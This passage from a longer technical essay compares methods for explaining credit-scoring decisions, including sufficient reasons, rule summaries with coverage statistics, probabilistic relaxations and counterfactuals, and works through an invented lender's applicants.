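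The size of the neighborhood strongly affects the length of the explanation. For models trained on the HELOC data, Bassan and colleagues put the features on a common scale and measured the smallest sufficient reason at three distances. It averaged 2.77 features when the other features could move by up to 0.1, 3.88 at 0.2 and 5.59 at 0.5. Someone who wanted shorter explanations could get them by shrinking the neighborhood, without making the model simpler.

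The easiest guarantee to check covers only past cases, like the rule Chen and colleagues reported that had no exception among 700 people. Cooper and Amgoud show that the checking time grows only in proportion to the number of records times the number of features. The person checking doesn't need to see inside the model. But past cases can yield reasons that contradict each other. Someone with records of a mouse and an eagle might conclude that animals that feed their young milk are mammals and that animals that lay eggs are not, but a platypus does both. Similarly, a new loan applicant could meet both the condition in one person's refusal letter and the condition in another person's approval letter. This can't happen if both guarantees hold for all possible inputs.

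### Subset-minimal and smallest reasons

Adding features to a sufficient reason never breaks the guarantee, so a lender could include irrelevant ones. Two stricter definitions rule this out. A sufficient reason is subset-minimal if dropping any of its features would break the guarantee. It is smallest, or cardinality-minimal, if no other sufficient reason for that decision has fewer features. Every smallest reason is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal reason can have many more features than the smallest one.

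Ignatiev and colleagues give a simple method for finding a subset-minimal reason, usually called greedy deletion. It starts with all the applicant's features and goes through them once. It drops each feature if the remaining ones still guarantee the decision and keeps it otherwise. Here is the method applied to Omar, who has A, B and C but not D, with the features in alphabetical order:

| Feature tried | What would remain | Lowest possible score | Result |
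|---|---|---|---|
| A, a recent default | B, C, income of $30,000 or more | 5 | Drop A |
| B, nearly full cards | C, income of $30,000 or more | 2 | Keep B |
| C, a short history | B, income of $30,000 or more | 3 | Keep C |
| Income of $30,000 or more | B, C | 5 | Drop income |

The method ends with B and C. This reason is subset-minimal because neither feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. A second pass is unnecessary, because a feature that was indispensable while more features were fixed stays indispensable when fewer are. Yet Omar's default (A) alone guarantees his rejection. The method dropped A because it tested A first, when the other features still guaranteed the rejection without it. In the reverse order, it would have dropped income, C and B, and ended with A.

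So the order in which a programmer happens to list the features can decide whether Omar's letter mentions his default. Asking for the smallest reason would settle his case but not Dana's, because her two reasons have two features each.

Ignatiev and colleagues reverse the search to find a smallest reason for any model. Their algorithm repeatedly tests the smallest candidate it has not yet ruled out by looking for a counterexample. For Omar, the first candidate contains no features, and an approved applicant with no penalties is a counterexample. This applicant differs from Omar on A, B and C, so any sufficient reason for Omar must include at least one of them. Each counterexample adds a requirement of this kind, and the first candidate without a counterexample is a smallest reason. The number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features.

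### Why checking is hard, and when it is easy

Greedy deletion needs only one check per feature, but a single check can take a great deal of computation. One approved applicant who fits a proposed reason is enough to refute it, so confirming the reason means ruling out every such applicant. With 20 yes-or-no features left free, there are more than a million combinations, and each further feature doubles the number.

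Cooper and Amgoud state that checking sufficiency over all inputs is, in general, co-NP-complete. No method can do it for every model in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Finding a smallest reason is harder still. Ignatiev and colleagues place that problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes built on top of NP. Roughly, even if every sufficiency check could be answered instantly, someone would still have to search through the candidate sets.

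These results describe the worst case, and many actual models have a structure that makes explanations easier to compute. Shih and colleagues convert a model into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that gives the same answer as the model for every input. Computing explanations from the diagram can be fast, although the conversion is NP-hard and the diagram can become very large. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) continues this work and contrasts such exact methods with those that only query the model, which work on larger models but give approximate explanations without hard guarantees.

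Additive models allow a better shortcut because their score is a constant plus a separate function of each feature, so the worst case for each feature can be worked out independently. The invented lender's points table is additive. The margin is the distance between a rejected applicant's score and the cut-off. A set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when the other features together could take away no more points than the margin.

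That also makes it easy to find a smallest reason, by releasing the features that could take away the fewest points first and stopping before the margin runs out.

- Omar has 10 points and a margin of 5. His income could take away nothing, his short history 2 points and his full cards 3. Releasing all three uses up the margin exactly, and his default remains as the reason.
- Dana has 7 points and a margin of 2. The absence of a default could take away nothing. Releasing either her history or her income uses up the 2 points, and her cards remain together with the other one.

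*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows which additive models this shortcut works for. If every feature has a fixed, short list of possible values, a computer can try each value, so checking a reason and finding a smallest one both take polynomial time, whatever the separate functions look like. With continuous features, both tasks remain easy when the functions are splines, which are smooth curves made of simple polynomial pieces. Both become co-NP-hard when the functions are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, because even a function of one number can have many peaks and dips.

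The result undermines the common assumption that additive models are automatically easy to explain. Ordinary scorecards are still easy enough that a lender using one can't blame computational difficulty for sending reasons that don't guarantee the rejection.

### Exact reasons for neural additive models

A neural additive model replaces the columns of a scorecard with small neural networks. Each network turns one feature, such as the age of the oldest account, into a number, and the model adds these numbers up. Releasing the least influential features first would again give a smallest reason, but inspecting a neural network doesn't show how far its output could fall. In their 2026 paper, Bassan and colleagues get around this problem in two stages.

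The first stage ranks the features by their worst-case effect, which is how far each could push the score toward the opposite decision if it varied within the neighborhood. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on each effect rather than computing it exactly. It repeatedly halves the gap between the bounds using a verifier, a program that can prove a statement about a network's output over a whole range of inputs, and stops once the bounds are tight enough to rank the features. Each network has only one input, so these proofs take relatively little computation, and many can run at once.

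The second stage finds the fewest features from the top of the list that guarantee the decision when fixed. It first checks whether fixing the top half is enough, then continues by binary search. For HELOC's 23 features, this takes about five checks of the full model, while greedy deletion needs 23. Sorting the list ensures that the result is a smallest sufficient reason, because replacing a feature in a sufficient reason with a more influential one from outside it keeps the guarantee.

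The algorithm was compared with two versions of greedy deletion. One goes through the features in their listed order, and the other orders them by how sensitive the output is to each. The averages cover 50 cases per dataset, with the other features free to move by 0.5. The CREDIT dataset has 1,000 loan records with 20 features.

| Method | HELOC: features | HELOC: seconds | CREDIT: features | CREDIT: seconds |
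|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort, then search | 5.59 | 318 | 3.76 | 133 |
| Greedy, listed order | 15.60 | 146 | 12.42 | 474 |
| Greedy, sensitivity order | 9.45 | 250 | 3.82 | 408 |

On HELOC the new method cuts the explanation from nearly 16 features to fewer than 6. It takes about twice as long as the simplest greedy version but still averages only a little over five minutes, which is tolerable when a lender has weeks to send the letter. The paper's general claim of large time savings holds for CREDIT but not for HELOC. On CREDIT the sensitivity order already produces reasons that are almost as short as possible, so the new method's gain there is speed.

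The HELOC reasons are still long by the standard of US credit law, where the official commentary discourages giving more than four. The 5.59 figure is also favorable, because Bassan and colleagues left out cases they considered trivial, including those where every feature had to stay in the explanation, and because the guarantee covers only a neighborhood. A guarantee over all inputs would require at least as many features.

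A further experiment shows why the researchers insist on proof. People usually interpret these models by plotting each small network's output at many points. When the researchers replaced every proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the explanations shrank to 3.04 features on HELOC and 2.67 on CREDIT, and the computation took 5 to 7 seconds. But the verifier could confirm only 25% of the HELOC explanations and 31% of the CREDIT ones, because the samples had missed dips between the points. An applicant who received one of these shorter explanations could not tell if it left out something the decision depended on.

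### When features interact

An additive model can't represent a penalty that depends on two features together. Suppose the invented lender counted a low income against only those people whose credit cards are nearly at their limit. A separate column for income couldn't express that rule. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies neural additive models with extra components that each take a small group of features.

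Their first result is that even if every group stays below a fixed size, finding a smallest sufficient reason is as hard as it is for neural networks in general, in the sense that both problems are at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Features can no longer be ranked one at a time, because the effect of releasing one depends on which others are free.

To get around this, they define a stricter test, strong sufficiency, which allows a free feature to take a different value in each component where it appears. In their example, the first and third of three yes-or-no features are fixed and the second is free. One component outputs −2 if the second feature is 0 and 3 if it is 1. The other outputs 3 if it is 0 and −2 if it is 1. The total is 1 either way, which is positive, so the decision is certain and the two fixed features are a sufficient reason. But under the strict test, the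 second feature may be 0 in the first component and 1 in the other, for a total of −4, so the two fixed features fail.

For a loan, the strict test requires the rejection to hold even for an applicant whose income is low in one part of the calculation and high in another. No such applicant exists, so the test may require features that the ordinary guarantee doesn't need. Any reason that passes the strict test also passes the ordinary one. But the strict test lets an algorithm bound each component separately and leave the choice of features to an optimization program, and the number of rounds then grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

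No stricter test is needed when the interactions fall into small, separate clusters. The algorithm treats each cluster as one component, so no feature belongs to two components and the result is a smallest reason in the ordinary sense. The table gives the average share of features in the explanation and the average time, with the other features free to move by 0.1.

| Data and model | New method | Greedy, listed order | Greedy, sensitivity order |
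|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, all pairs interact (strict test) | 38.4%, 910 s | 72.0%, 3,596 s | 77.5%, 3,600 s |
| HELOC, small clusters | 21.1%, 710 s | 55.2%, 2,991 s | 62.3%, 3,216 s |
| German Credit, all pairs interact (strict test) | 64.9%, 137 s | 77.7%, 3,550 s | 73.9%, 3,570 s |
| German Credit, small clusters | 31.3%, 216 s | 66.3%, 3,064 s | 54.8%, 1,620 s |

The strict test does well on these two datasets, but it gave the shortest explanations on only four of the paper's nine, while the clustered version did so on all nine. The clustered model still looks like the better choice for credit data. On HELOC it was also more accurate, at 74.1%, than the model in which all pairs interact (72.5%) and the earlier paper's purely additive model (69.0%).

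At the same distance of 0.1, the additive model needed 2.77 of HELOC's 23 features, or about 12%, while the more accurate clustered model needed 21%. The two papers trained and tested their models separately, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a lender who adopts a somewhat more accurate model may have to send longer letters or settle for a weaker guarantee.

### What a proof about the model leaves open

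A sufficient reason describes what the model does with the data it receives. If the lender recorded Dana's income as $27,000 when it was $37,000, B and D are still a sufficient reason for the decision on the recorded application. The proof would contain no mistake, but the letter would be based on the wrong income.

The guarantee also doesn't make the rule reasonable. If a lender refused everyone born on a Tuesday, it could give each of them a short explanation whose condition guarantees the rejection, but the rule would still be arbitrary. The problem was milder in Bassan and colleagues' HELOC experiment, where all the explanations passed verification but the model was wrong about nearly a third of the people in the data.

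Sufficient reasons can show whether a decision is biased, within limits. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender or ethnicity, could reverse it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when all its sufficient reasons contain a protected feature, so a single reason without one shows that the decision is unbiased by this definition. The definition covers only features listed as protected, so a model that relied on an unlisted stand-in for ethnicity would still count as unbiased.

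They also prove that a model can make biased decisions if even one sufficient reason for any of its decisions contains a protected feature. Suppose a law made income a protected feature. The decision about Dana would be unbiased, because B and C guarantee her rejection whatever her income. Her other sufficient reason, B and D, would show that the model's decision depends on income for some applicants. For example, the lender would reject an applicant with nearly full cards, a low income and no other penalty, but would approve the same applicant with a higher income. If the lender gave Dana only the first reason, the explanation would be true, but she would not know about the second.

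## How short and how widely true should the condition be?

Dana's lender could give her a sufficient reason by copying her whole application into the letter: "We refuse everyone who has no recent default, has used 95% of their card limits, has a credit history of 14 months and earns $27,000." That condition guarantees a refusal. But Dana would have to work out which parts mattered, and the condition might apply to nobody else. A lender that used the HELOC features would have to list 23 values.

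Removing the unnecessary features makes the condition shorter and tends to raise its coverage, the number or share of people it applies to, because everyone who meets the longer condition also meets the shorter one. But length is a poor guide to which of two different reasons has higher coverage. Of the lender's 1,000 past applicants, 80 have a recent default (A), while 90 have both nearly full cards and a low income (B and D). An applicant with all three features therefore has a one-feature reason that covers 80 people and a two-feature reason that covers 90.

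### Rules with no exception in the records

Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, developed a method that takes both length and coverage into account. It needs only a set of past applications and the model's prediction for each of them. A rule is a list of conditions joined by "and", and it must pass two tests:

- Relevance: the applicant meets every condition in the rule.
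- Consistency: every past applicant who meets all the conditions got the same prediction as this applicant.

A rule that passes both is globally consistent. Rudin and Shaposhnik then judge it by its number of conditions (sparsity) and the number of past applicants who meet it (support). They want few conditions and large support, partly because a rule that covers only a handful of people may hold for them by chance.

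They find the shortest rule with an integer program, an optimization problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Let b<sub>p</sub> be 1 if the rule includes condition p and 0 if it does not, using only conditions that the applicant meets. For a refused applicant, the program is:

Minimize Σ b<sub>p</sub> such that, for every approved past applicant i, the sum of b<sub>p</sub> over the conditions p that i fails is at least 1.

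Every approved applicant must fail at least one condition in the rule. Finding the shortest such rule is a version of the minimum set cover problem, which is NP-hard, but commercial software usually solved it in under 15 seconds on the HELOC data.

Dana meets four candidate conditions: no recent default, nearly full cards, a short credit history and a low income. One approved applicant has nearly full cards but no other penalty, so the rule must include either a short history or a low income to exclude that applicant. Another approved applicant meets every condition except nearly full cards, so the rule must include that condition too. The remaining approved applicants add no further requirements. The shortest rules therefore combine nearly full cards with either a short history or a low income.

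A second program finds the widest rule up to a chosen length k. It adds a variable r<sub>i</sub> for each refused past applicant, which is 1 if that person meets the rule:

The objective is to maximize Σ r<sub>i</sub>, subject to the constraints above, Σ b<sub>p</sub> ≤ k, and the requirement that, for every refused past applicant i, the sum of b<sub>p</sub> over the conditions that i fails is at most M(1 − r<sub>i</sub>).

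M is any number at least as large as the number of candidate conditions. The last constraint allows r<sub>i</sub> to be 1 only if person i meets all of the chosen conditions. With k = 2, the program picks B and D for Dana because that rule covers 90 people, while the rule using B and C covers only 60.

The results of both programs depend on which applicants are in the records. Suppose every past applicant with a short history and a low income also had another penalty. Then the rule would not need to include B, and "a short history and a low income" would count as globally consistent. But a new applicant with only those two penalties would have 4 points, and the lender would approve them.

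### Length and coverage in the HELOC data

In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) generated rules for everyone in the HELOC dataset, first with the program that finds the shortest rule and then with the program that finds the most widely true one.

| Rule requested | Average number of conditions | Rules that cover fewer than 10 people |
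|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 | 9.7% |
| Widest of the same length | 2.9 | 4.7% |
| Widest with one more condition allowed | 3.6 | 1.2% |
| Widest with two more conditions allowed | 4.4 | 0.2% |

Choosing the most widely true of the shortest rules halves the share of very narrow rules without lengthening the letter, so a lender should do at least that. Allowing two more conditions nearly eliminates narrow rules, but it raises the average number of conditions to slightly more than four, the most reasons that the commentary on US credit law advises lenders to give.

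Longer rules cover more people because the program can change the whole rule when it adds a condition. If the other conditions stayed the same, the extra one could only narrow the rule. But the extra condition excludes some approved applicants, which allows the other thresholds to be looser. The two-condition rule mentioned earlier covers 700 people and requires an outside risk estimate of 63 or less. For a different applicant, Chen and colleagues report a three-condition rule that covers 812 people. It allows a risk estimate of up to 71, but also requires a credit inquiry within about the last month and a record in which at most 84% of accounts were never delinquent.

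Rudin and Shaposhnik tried the method on eight kinds of model, including decision trees and support vector machines. The rules built from yes-or-no conditions again averaged fewer than three conditions. They covered 778 people on average, but about one in ten covered 17 or fewer.

For some applicants, there may be no rule that covers enough people to be worth sending. The online tool that Chen and colleagues built gives the shortest rule it can find that covers more than 10 people. If there is none, it lowers the minimum to five. If that fails too, it treats the applicant as an outlier and displays an error message. A US lender would still have to give that applicant the principal reasons for the rejection.

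### Can one rule be the reason for a refusal?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that one short rule can justify a refusal even when the whole model is long. Her example is a model made of rules joined by "or". It denies a loan if the credit history is too short and there is at least one bad past account, or if there are at least four bad past accounts, or if there is a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts. Such a model could have hundreds of rules, but the lender would need to show an applicant only one rule that the applicant meets. Rudin calls this "a defining reason", because the model would deny the loan whatever the rest of the file contained.

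The argument is sound for models of that form and also for the invented lender, whose points table is equivalent to "refuse if A, or if B and C, or if B and D". Each of these three conditions is a sufficient reason for refusal across all possible applicants, so nobody needs to consult the records.

The 700-person rule, by contrast, is a pattern that an algorithm found in the predictions of a model that adds up points from many features. If a future applicant met the rule but had an unusually good record otherwise, the model could still rate that person as low risk. A rule can also include features the model doesn't use, as the earlier rule about applicants under 20 does, which is why Rudin and Shaposhnik call their rules "summary-explanations" rather than "explanations".

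A lender could make Rudin's argument apply by building its model out of rules, but the model may be less accurate. Another team in the FICO competition built such a model, and Chen and colleagues compared it with their own additive model. The AUC was about 0.62 for the rules and 0.80 for the additive model. This is the probability that a model ranks a random person who defaulted as riskier than a random person who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the rules, since a model that outputs only yes or no can't rank the people within each group. Still, lenders usually want a ranking because it lets them move the cut-off.

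### From 700 past cases to the next applicant

The model rejected all 700 people who met the rule. If they were independent draws from the same population as future applicants, we can say with 95% confidence that the rule has at most about one exception in 230 people. If the model would approve a fraction p of all people who meet the rule, the chance of seeing no approvals among 700 is (1 − p)<sup>700</sup>. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/700, or 0.43%. (The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.)

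That reasoning applies only if someone chose the rule before looking at the records. Here an algorithm searched the records for a rule without exceptions, and among many candidates, a few will have no exceptions by luck. Suppose the applicant meets 230 candidate conditions, ten for each HELOC feature, which form 26,335 pairs. To keep the chance that any of those pairs has no exceptions by luck at 5%, the 3 in the formula must increase to 3 + ln 26,335, or about 13.2.

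| People covered, none of them an exception | Highest plausible exception rate, rule chosen in advance | Same, rule found by searching 26,335 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.43% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 12% |
| 10 | 26% | 73% |

The corrected figures are conservative because many of the pairs overlap heavily. Even so, the 700-person rule gives fairly good assurance about the next person it covers, while a ten-person rule gives almost none.

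Peng, Dai and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Explaining with Greater Support*. They drew 1,000 of the roughly 10,000 records in the HELOC dataset, found the rule of up to four conditions that covered the most people in that sample without an exception, and checked it against the full dataset. Over 40 repetitions, the rules covered an average of 30 people in the sample. For a rule chosen in advance, 30 cases without an exception would put the exception rate at no more than about 10%. In the full dataset, the rules covered about 322 people, and 21% of those were exceptions. For the shortest rules, which covered only three or four people in the sample, the figure was 25%.

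The experiment appears to use actual repayment as the outcome, rather than a model's predictions. Repayment depends partly on luck, so rules about it probably fail more often than rules about a model's decisions. This would also explain why the rules covered far fewer people than the hundreds that Rudin and Shaposhnik report. But the statistical bound applies equally to both kinds of outcome, and the exception rate was about twice what the bound allows.

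A follow-up, *An Improved Summary–Explanation Method for Promoting Trust Through Greater Support* (2025), includes a similar test on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers. Rules with no exceptions among 300 to 3,000 sampled customers held for 78% to 82% of the customers who met their conditions in the full data. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right almost as often, since 78% of all the customers had that outcome.

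A lender can avoid most of this problem by setting some records aside and testing the finished rule on them, which makes the simple 3/n calculation valid again. A lender with access to the model can do better by testing whether the rule is a sufficient reason, which takes only addition for a points table. Rules found in past records are therefore most useful to people who can't inspect the model, such as an outside auditor or a lender that buys its scores from another company.

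### Shorter conditions that allow exceptions

If exceptions are likely anyway, a lender might accept some of them openly in return for a shorter or wider condition. The best-known method of this kind is Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018. They judge a rule R for applicant x by two probabilities, where z is a case drawn at random from some chosen distribution:

precision(R) = Pr( f(z) = f(x), given that z meets R )

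coverage(R) = Pr( z meets R )

The method looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision reaches a set level, such as 95%. It estimates precision by running the model on altered versions of the applicant's data, so it can establish that a rule reaches that level only with a certain confidence.

A letter to Dana could name only her nearly full cards (B). The lender refuses applicants with B in seven of the eight combinations of A, C and D. The exception is an applicant with no other penalty, who has 3 points. If all eight combinations are equally common, the precision of B is 7/8, or 87.5%. B alone would then pass at a required precision of 85% but fail at 95%.

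Real applicants are not spread evenly over the combinations. Suppose the averages given earlier for all applicants (1.0 point on B, 1.2 on C and 0.6 on D) describe the lender's 1,000 past applicants. Then about 333 have nearly full cards, 600 have a short history, 300 have a low income and 80 have a recent default.

| Assumption about applicants with nearly full cards | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All eight combinations of A, C and D are equally common | 87.5% |
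| A, C and D occur independently, at the rates for all past applicants | 74% |
| They are the 333 people in the records | At most 69% |

The second figure is 1 − 0.92 × 0.4 × 0.7. The third follows from the group sizes. 60 people have both B and C, 90 have both B and D, and 80 have A, so the lender can have refused at most 230 of the 333. Treating the features as independent gives too high a figure because short histories are much rarer among people with nearly full cards (18%) than among all applicants (60%). Saying that "87.5% of people with nearly full cards are refused" would therefore be badly misleading about this lender's actual customers, even though the arithmetic is correct.

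Computer scientists who study exact guarantees have a similar relaxation, the probabilistic sufficient reason. It is a set S of the applicant's feature values for which

Pr( f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ.

With δ = 1, this is an ordinary sufficient reason, provided that every case has some chance of being drawn. When δ is below 1, adding a true fact about the applicant can make a reason weaker. If the eight combinations are equally likely, the lender refuses in 87.5% of cases when only B is fixed. If the letter adds that Dana has no recent default, only C and D remain free, and the lender refuses in three of the four combinations, or 75%.

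This breaks the greedy deletion method described earlier, which goes through the features once and drops each one it can. Set δ at 80% and test Dana's features in the order C, D, B, A:

1. C can go, because the remaining features guarantee the refusal.
2. D has to stay, because B with no default gives only 75%.
3. B has to stay, because D with no default gives 50%.
4. The absence of a default can go, because B and D guarantee the refusal.

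The method ends with B and D, although B alone would have been enough. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) proved that no polynomial-time method can find a subset-minimal reason for a decision tree under a probabilistic guarantee, unless P = NP. If the guarantee is exact, a computer can find one quickly.

Peng and colleagues instead allow exceptions among past cases. They call a rule q-consistent if at least a fraction q of the past applicants who meet it had the same outcome as the person receiving the explanation. Their program resembles the one for the widest rule, but it lets r<sub>i</sub> be 1 for people with the opposite outcome too, and it adds the constraint

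Σ (a<sub>i</sub> − q) r<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0,

where a<sub>i</sub> is 1 if person i had the same outcome and 0 otherwise. At q = 0.85, each person who fits adds 0.15 to the sum and each exception subtracts 0.85, so almost six people who fit are needed to offset one exception.

In the samples of 1,000 records, allowing 15% exceptions raised the average coverage from 30 people to 156. On the full dataset, these looser rules covered about 1,543 people and held for 78% of them, while the rules with no exceptions in the sample covered 322 and held for 79%. Requiring a perfect record in the sample therefore reduced coverage by four-fifths and improved accuracy by almost nothing. But the looser rules still fell short of their 85% target on the full dataset, so a lender shouldn't quote the sample percentage as if it described future applicants.

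Computing time is another drawback. The exact program took about 40 minutes per explanation with 1,000 records and did not finish within two hours with 4,000. A shortcut that solves many small random pieces of the problem took about four seconds regardless of the number of records. But when it used all the records, its rules held for only 77% of the people they covered, again below 85%.

The 2025 follow-up shows the trade-off between consistency and coverage for one applicant. A rule without exceptions covers 88 people, and a rule that is 82% consistent covers 2,114. The follow-up argues for the larger rule because people find well-supported explanations more convincing, but its experiments measured only coverage, consistency and computing time, and involved no applicants. About 380 people also met the larger rule's conditions but had the other outcome. An applicant who learned of them could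 fairly ask what made her case different. For Dana, the answer would be her short history or her low income, which a letter naming only her cards leaves out. A condition with many exceptions can describe how a lender usually decides, but it doesn't explain a particular refusal.

### Choosing among reasons by coverage

Dana has two exact reasons of equal length. The one with her income applies to 90 people and the other to 60, so the lender can choose the one that applies to more people. This rule is principled and harder to manipulate than the order in which a programmer lists the features, but the result still depends on who has applied before. If the lender began to attract many students with full cards and short histories, the second group could outgrow the first. Dana's letter would then name her credit history instead, even though her application and the points had not changed.

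Cooper and Amgoud use coverage more cautiously. They compare which people two reasons cover and ignore how many. They discard a reason only if another valid reason covers all the same feasible cases and more. B with D does not cover Omar, who has nearly full cards and a short history but a good income. Both of Dana's reasons therefore survive, regardless of the counts of 90 and 60.

The test also removes redundant reasons whose features the model does use. In one example, a model gives a certain result to anyone who is a woman or is pregnant. For a pregnant woman, either fact is a sufficient reason by itself, but being pregnant covers only some of the people that being a woman covers, so the test drops pregnancy as a reason.

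A decision can have a huge number of redundant reasons. To adapt another of Cooper and Amgoud's examples to lending, suppose a model refuses people solely because of a warning flag from a credit bureau, and the bureau sets the flag whenever at least 11 of 22 danger signs are present. Any 11 signs then guarantee a refusal, so an applicant with all 22 has 705,432 different reasons for her refusal, as well as the flag itself. Each list of 11 signs covers only some of the people with the flag, so Cooper and Amgoud's test leaves the flag as the only reason. That describes the model correctly, but an applicant who learns only that she was flagged would still need to ask the bureau why.

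Cooper and Amgoud also define faster versions that use a sample, such as a set of past applicants, but a reason can look redundant in a sample when it isn't. Suppose all 60 past applicants with B and C also had D. Within the records, B with D would cover those 60 people and 30 more, so the test would discard B with C. But only B with C applies to a new applicant like Omar, who lacks D.

Explanations based on a sample can also contradict each other, as in the platypus example, so they lack a kind of coherence that Cooper and Amgoud consider desirable. In the earlier lending example, the records include nobody whose only penalties are a short history and a low income. Based on those records, the lender could tell Dana that it refuses people with those two features. It could also tell an approved applicant that it accepts people who have no recent default and have used 70% of their card limits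 or less. A new applicant whose only penalties are a short history and a low income would meet both conditions.

### Widening values into ranges

The invented lender's features are yes-or-no facts, but applications mostly contain numbers. A sufficient reason in the strict sense fixes each number at the applicant's own value, as in "95% of card limits used and a credit history of 14 months". This condition is short and guarantees a refusal, but almost no other applicant has exactly those values.

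Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, solve this by replacing each value with a set of values. An inflated explanation gives each feature j in the reason a set E<sub>j</sub> that includes the applicant's own value, such that:

For every z: if z<sub>j</sub> is in E<sub>j</sub> for every feature j in the reason, then f(z) = f(x).

No E<sub>j</sub> can grow further without breaking the guarantee. For Dana, 95% card use widens to anything above 70%, and 14 months to anything under 24. The letter still has two conditions, but it now applies to 60 past applicants instead of perhaps one. She also learns the thresholds, which she could not have guessed from her own figures.

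The algorithm starts from a subset-minimal reason and widens one feature at a time. For categories such as occupation, it tries adding each of the other values and keeps those that still guarantee the same result. For numbers, it moves the ends of the range outward. In the paper's main example, a student's final score is the larger of two numbers: the mark on an optional research project, or 30% of the quiz mark plus 60% of the exam mark plus 10% of the homework mark. A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. One student gets a B with 5 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on the homework and 8 on the project. A minimal reason is "5 on the quiz and 8 on the project". The inflated version is "0 to 6.6 on the quiz and 7 to 8.8 on the project". With 6.6 on the quiz and perfect exam and homework marks, the weighted sum is 0.3 × 6.6 + 6 + 1 = 8.98, which is still below 9.

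The result can depend on which feature the algorithm widens first. Suppose the lender instead refused anyone whose card use, in percent, exceeded the length of their credit history, in months, by 60 or more. Dana's difference is 95 − 14 = 81. Widening card use first gives "card use of 74% or more and a history of 14 months or less". Widening the history first gives "card use of 95% or more and a history of 35 months or less". Both conditions are correct, and neither can be widened further. But they would give Dana very different impressions of how full her cards could be, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either.

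For numerical data, Rudin and Shaposhnik's method first sets every threshold at the applicant's own value. This is enough to find the shortest rule, because tightening a threshold never creates an exception. The method then loosens the thresholds to cover as many past applicants as possible without including anyone who got the opposite prediction. On HELOC, these rules averaged 2.14 conditions and covered 1,020 people, so they were shorter and covered more people than the rules built from preset yes-or-no conditions. However, they are still guaranteed to hold only for the people in the records, and one in ten covered 29 people or fewer.

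## What does a counterfactual explanation add?

A sufficient reason names features that made a refusal certain, but the applicant can't always work out from it what would have led to an approval. The lender can truthfully tell Omar that his recent default (A) guaranteed his refusal. But without the default, his nearly full cards (B) and short credit history (C) would still have given him 5 points, enough for the lender to refuse him. A counterfactual explanation instead describes an altered application that the lender would have approved.

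### The nearest approved application

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a person got a certain score because some variables had certain values, and would have got a different score if those variables had had other stated values and everything else had stayed the same. In their example, an applicant was refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and would have got it with an income of £45,000. Many such statements are true of any refusal, since an income of £60,000 would presumably also have been enough, so Wachter and colleagues look for the one that changes the application least.

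Write x for the application, s(x′) for the model's score on an altered application x′, and y′ for the score the applicant needed. The method solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(s(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term penalizes changes that miss the target score, and the distance d penalizes large changes. A program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. The program runs the search from several random points because it can get stuck, and the different end points can serve as alternative explanations.

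The result depends heavily on the distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ<sub>k</sub> |x<sub>k</sub> − x′<sub>k</sub>| / MAD<sub>k</sub>

where MAD<sub>k</sub>, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between people's values of feature k and the median value. A change therefore counts as small if people differ a lot on that feature. Suppose the deviations are 20 percentage points for card use, 40 months for credit history and $12,000 for income.

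| Change that gets Dana approved | Distance |
|---|---|
| Card use from 95% to 70% | 25/20 = 1.25 |
| History from 14 to 24 months, and income from $27,000 to $30,000 | 10/40 + 3,000/12,000 = 0.5 |

The nearest approved application differs from Dana's in two features, although changing one would have been enough. If the lender's applicants had more similar credit histories, with a deviation of 8 months, the distance for history and income would rise to 1.5 and the method would choose the change in cards instead. Two lenders with the same points and cut-off could therefore give Dana different counterfactuals because their customers differ.

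A badly chosen distance can produce an impossible counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The network predicted a below-average result for one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. When the distance counted one grade point the same as one exam point, the nearest hypothetical student with an average prediction had an impossible grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. Adjusting for the spread of each feature changed these values to 2.9 and 34.1.

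Their preferred distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, but the number it changes varies a lot between models. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to 5,000 HELOC applications and four models with accuracies between 71% and 74%. The average counterfactual changed 1.5 features for boosted decision trees, 2.5 for a support vector machine, 4.9 for logistic regression and 8.9 for a neural network. Adjusting the distance to favor the most predictive features shortened the explanations by at most a fifth. A lender that wants short counterfactuals may gain more by choosing a different model of similar accuracy.

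### Important features may not settle the decision

Lenders often explain a score by ranking the features that contributed most to it. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) argues that such rankings explain decisions poorly. It mainly criticizes SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values. To compute these values, one starts from a default case, replaces its feature values with the person's one at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the score. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it produces over all possible orders.

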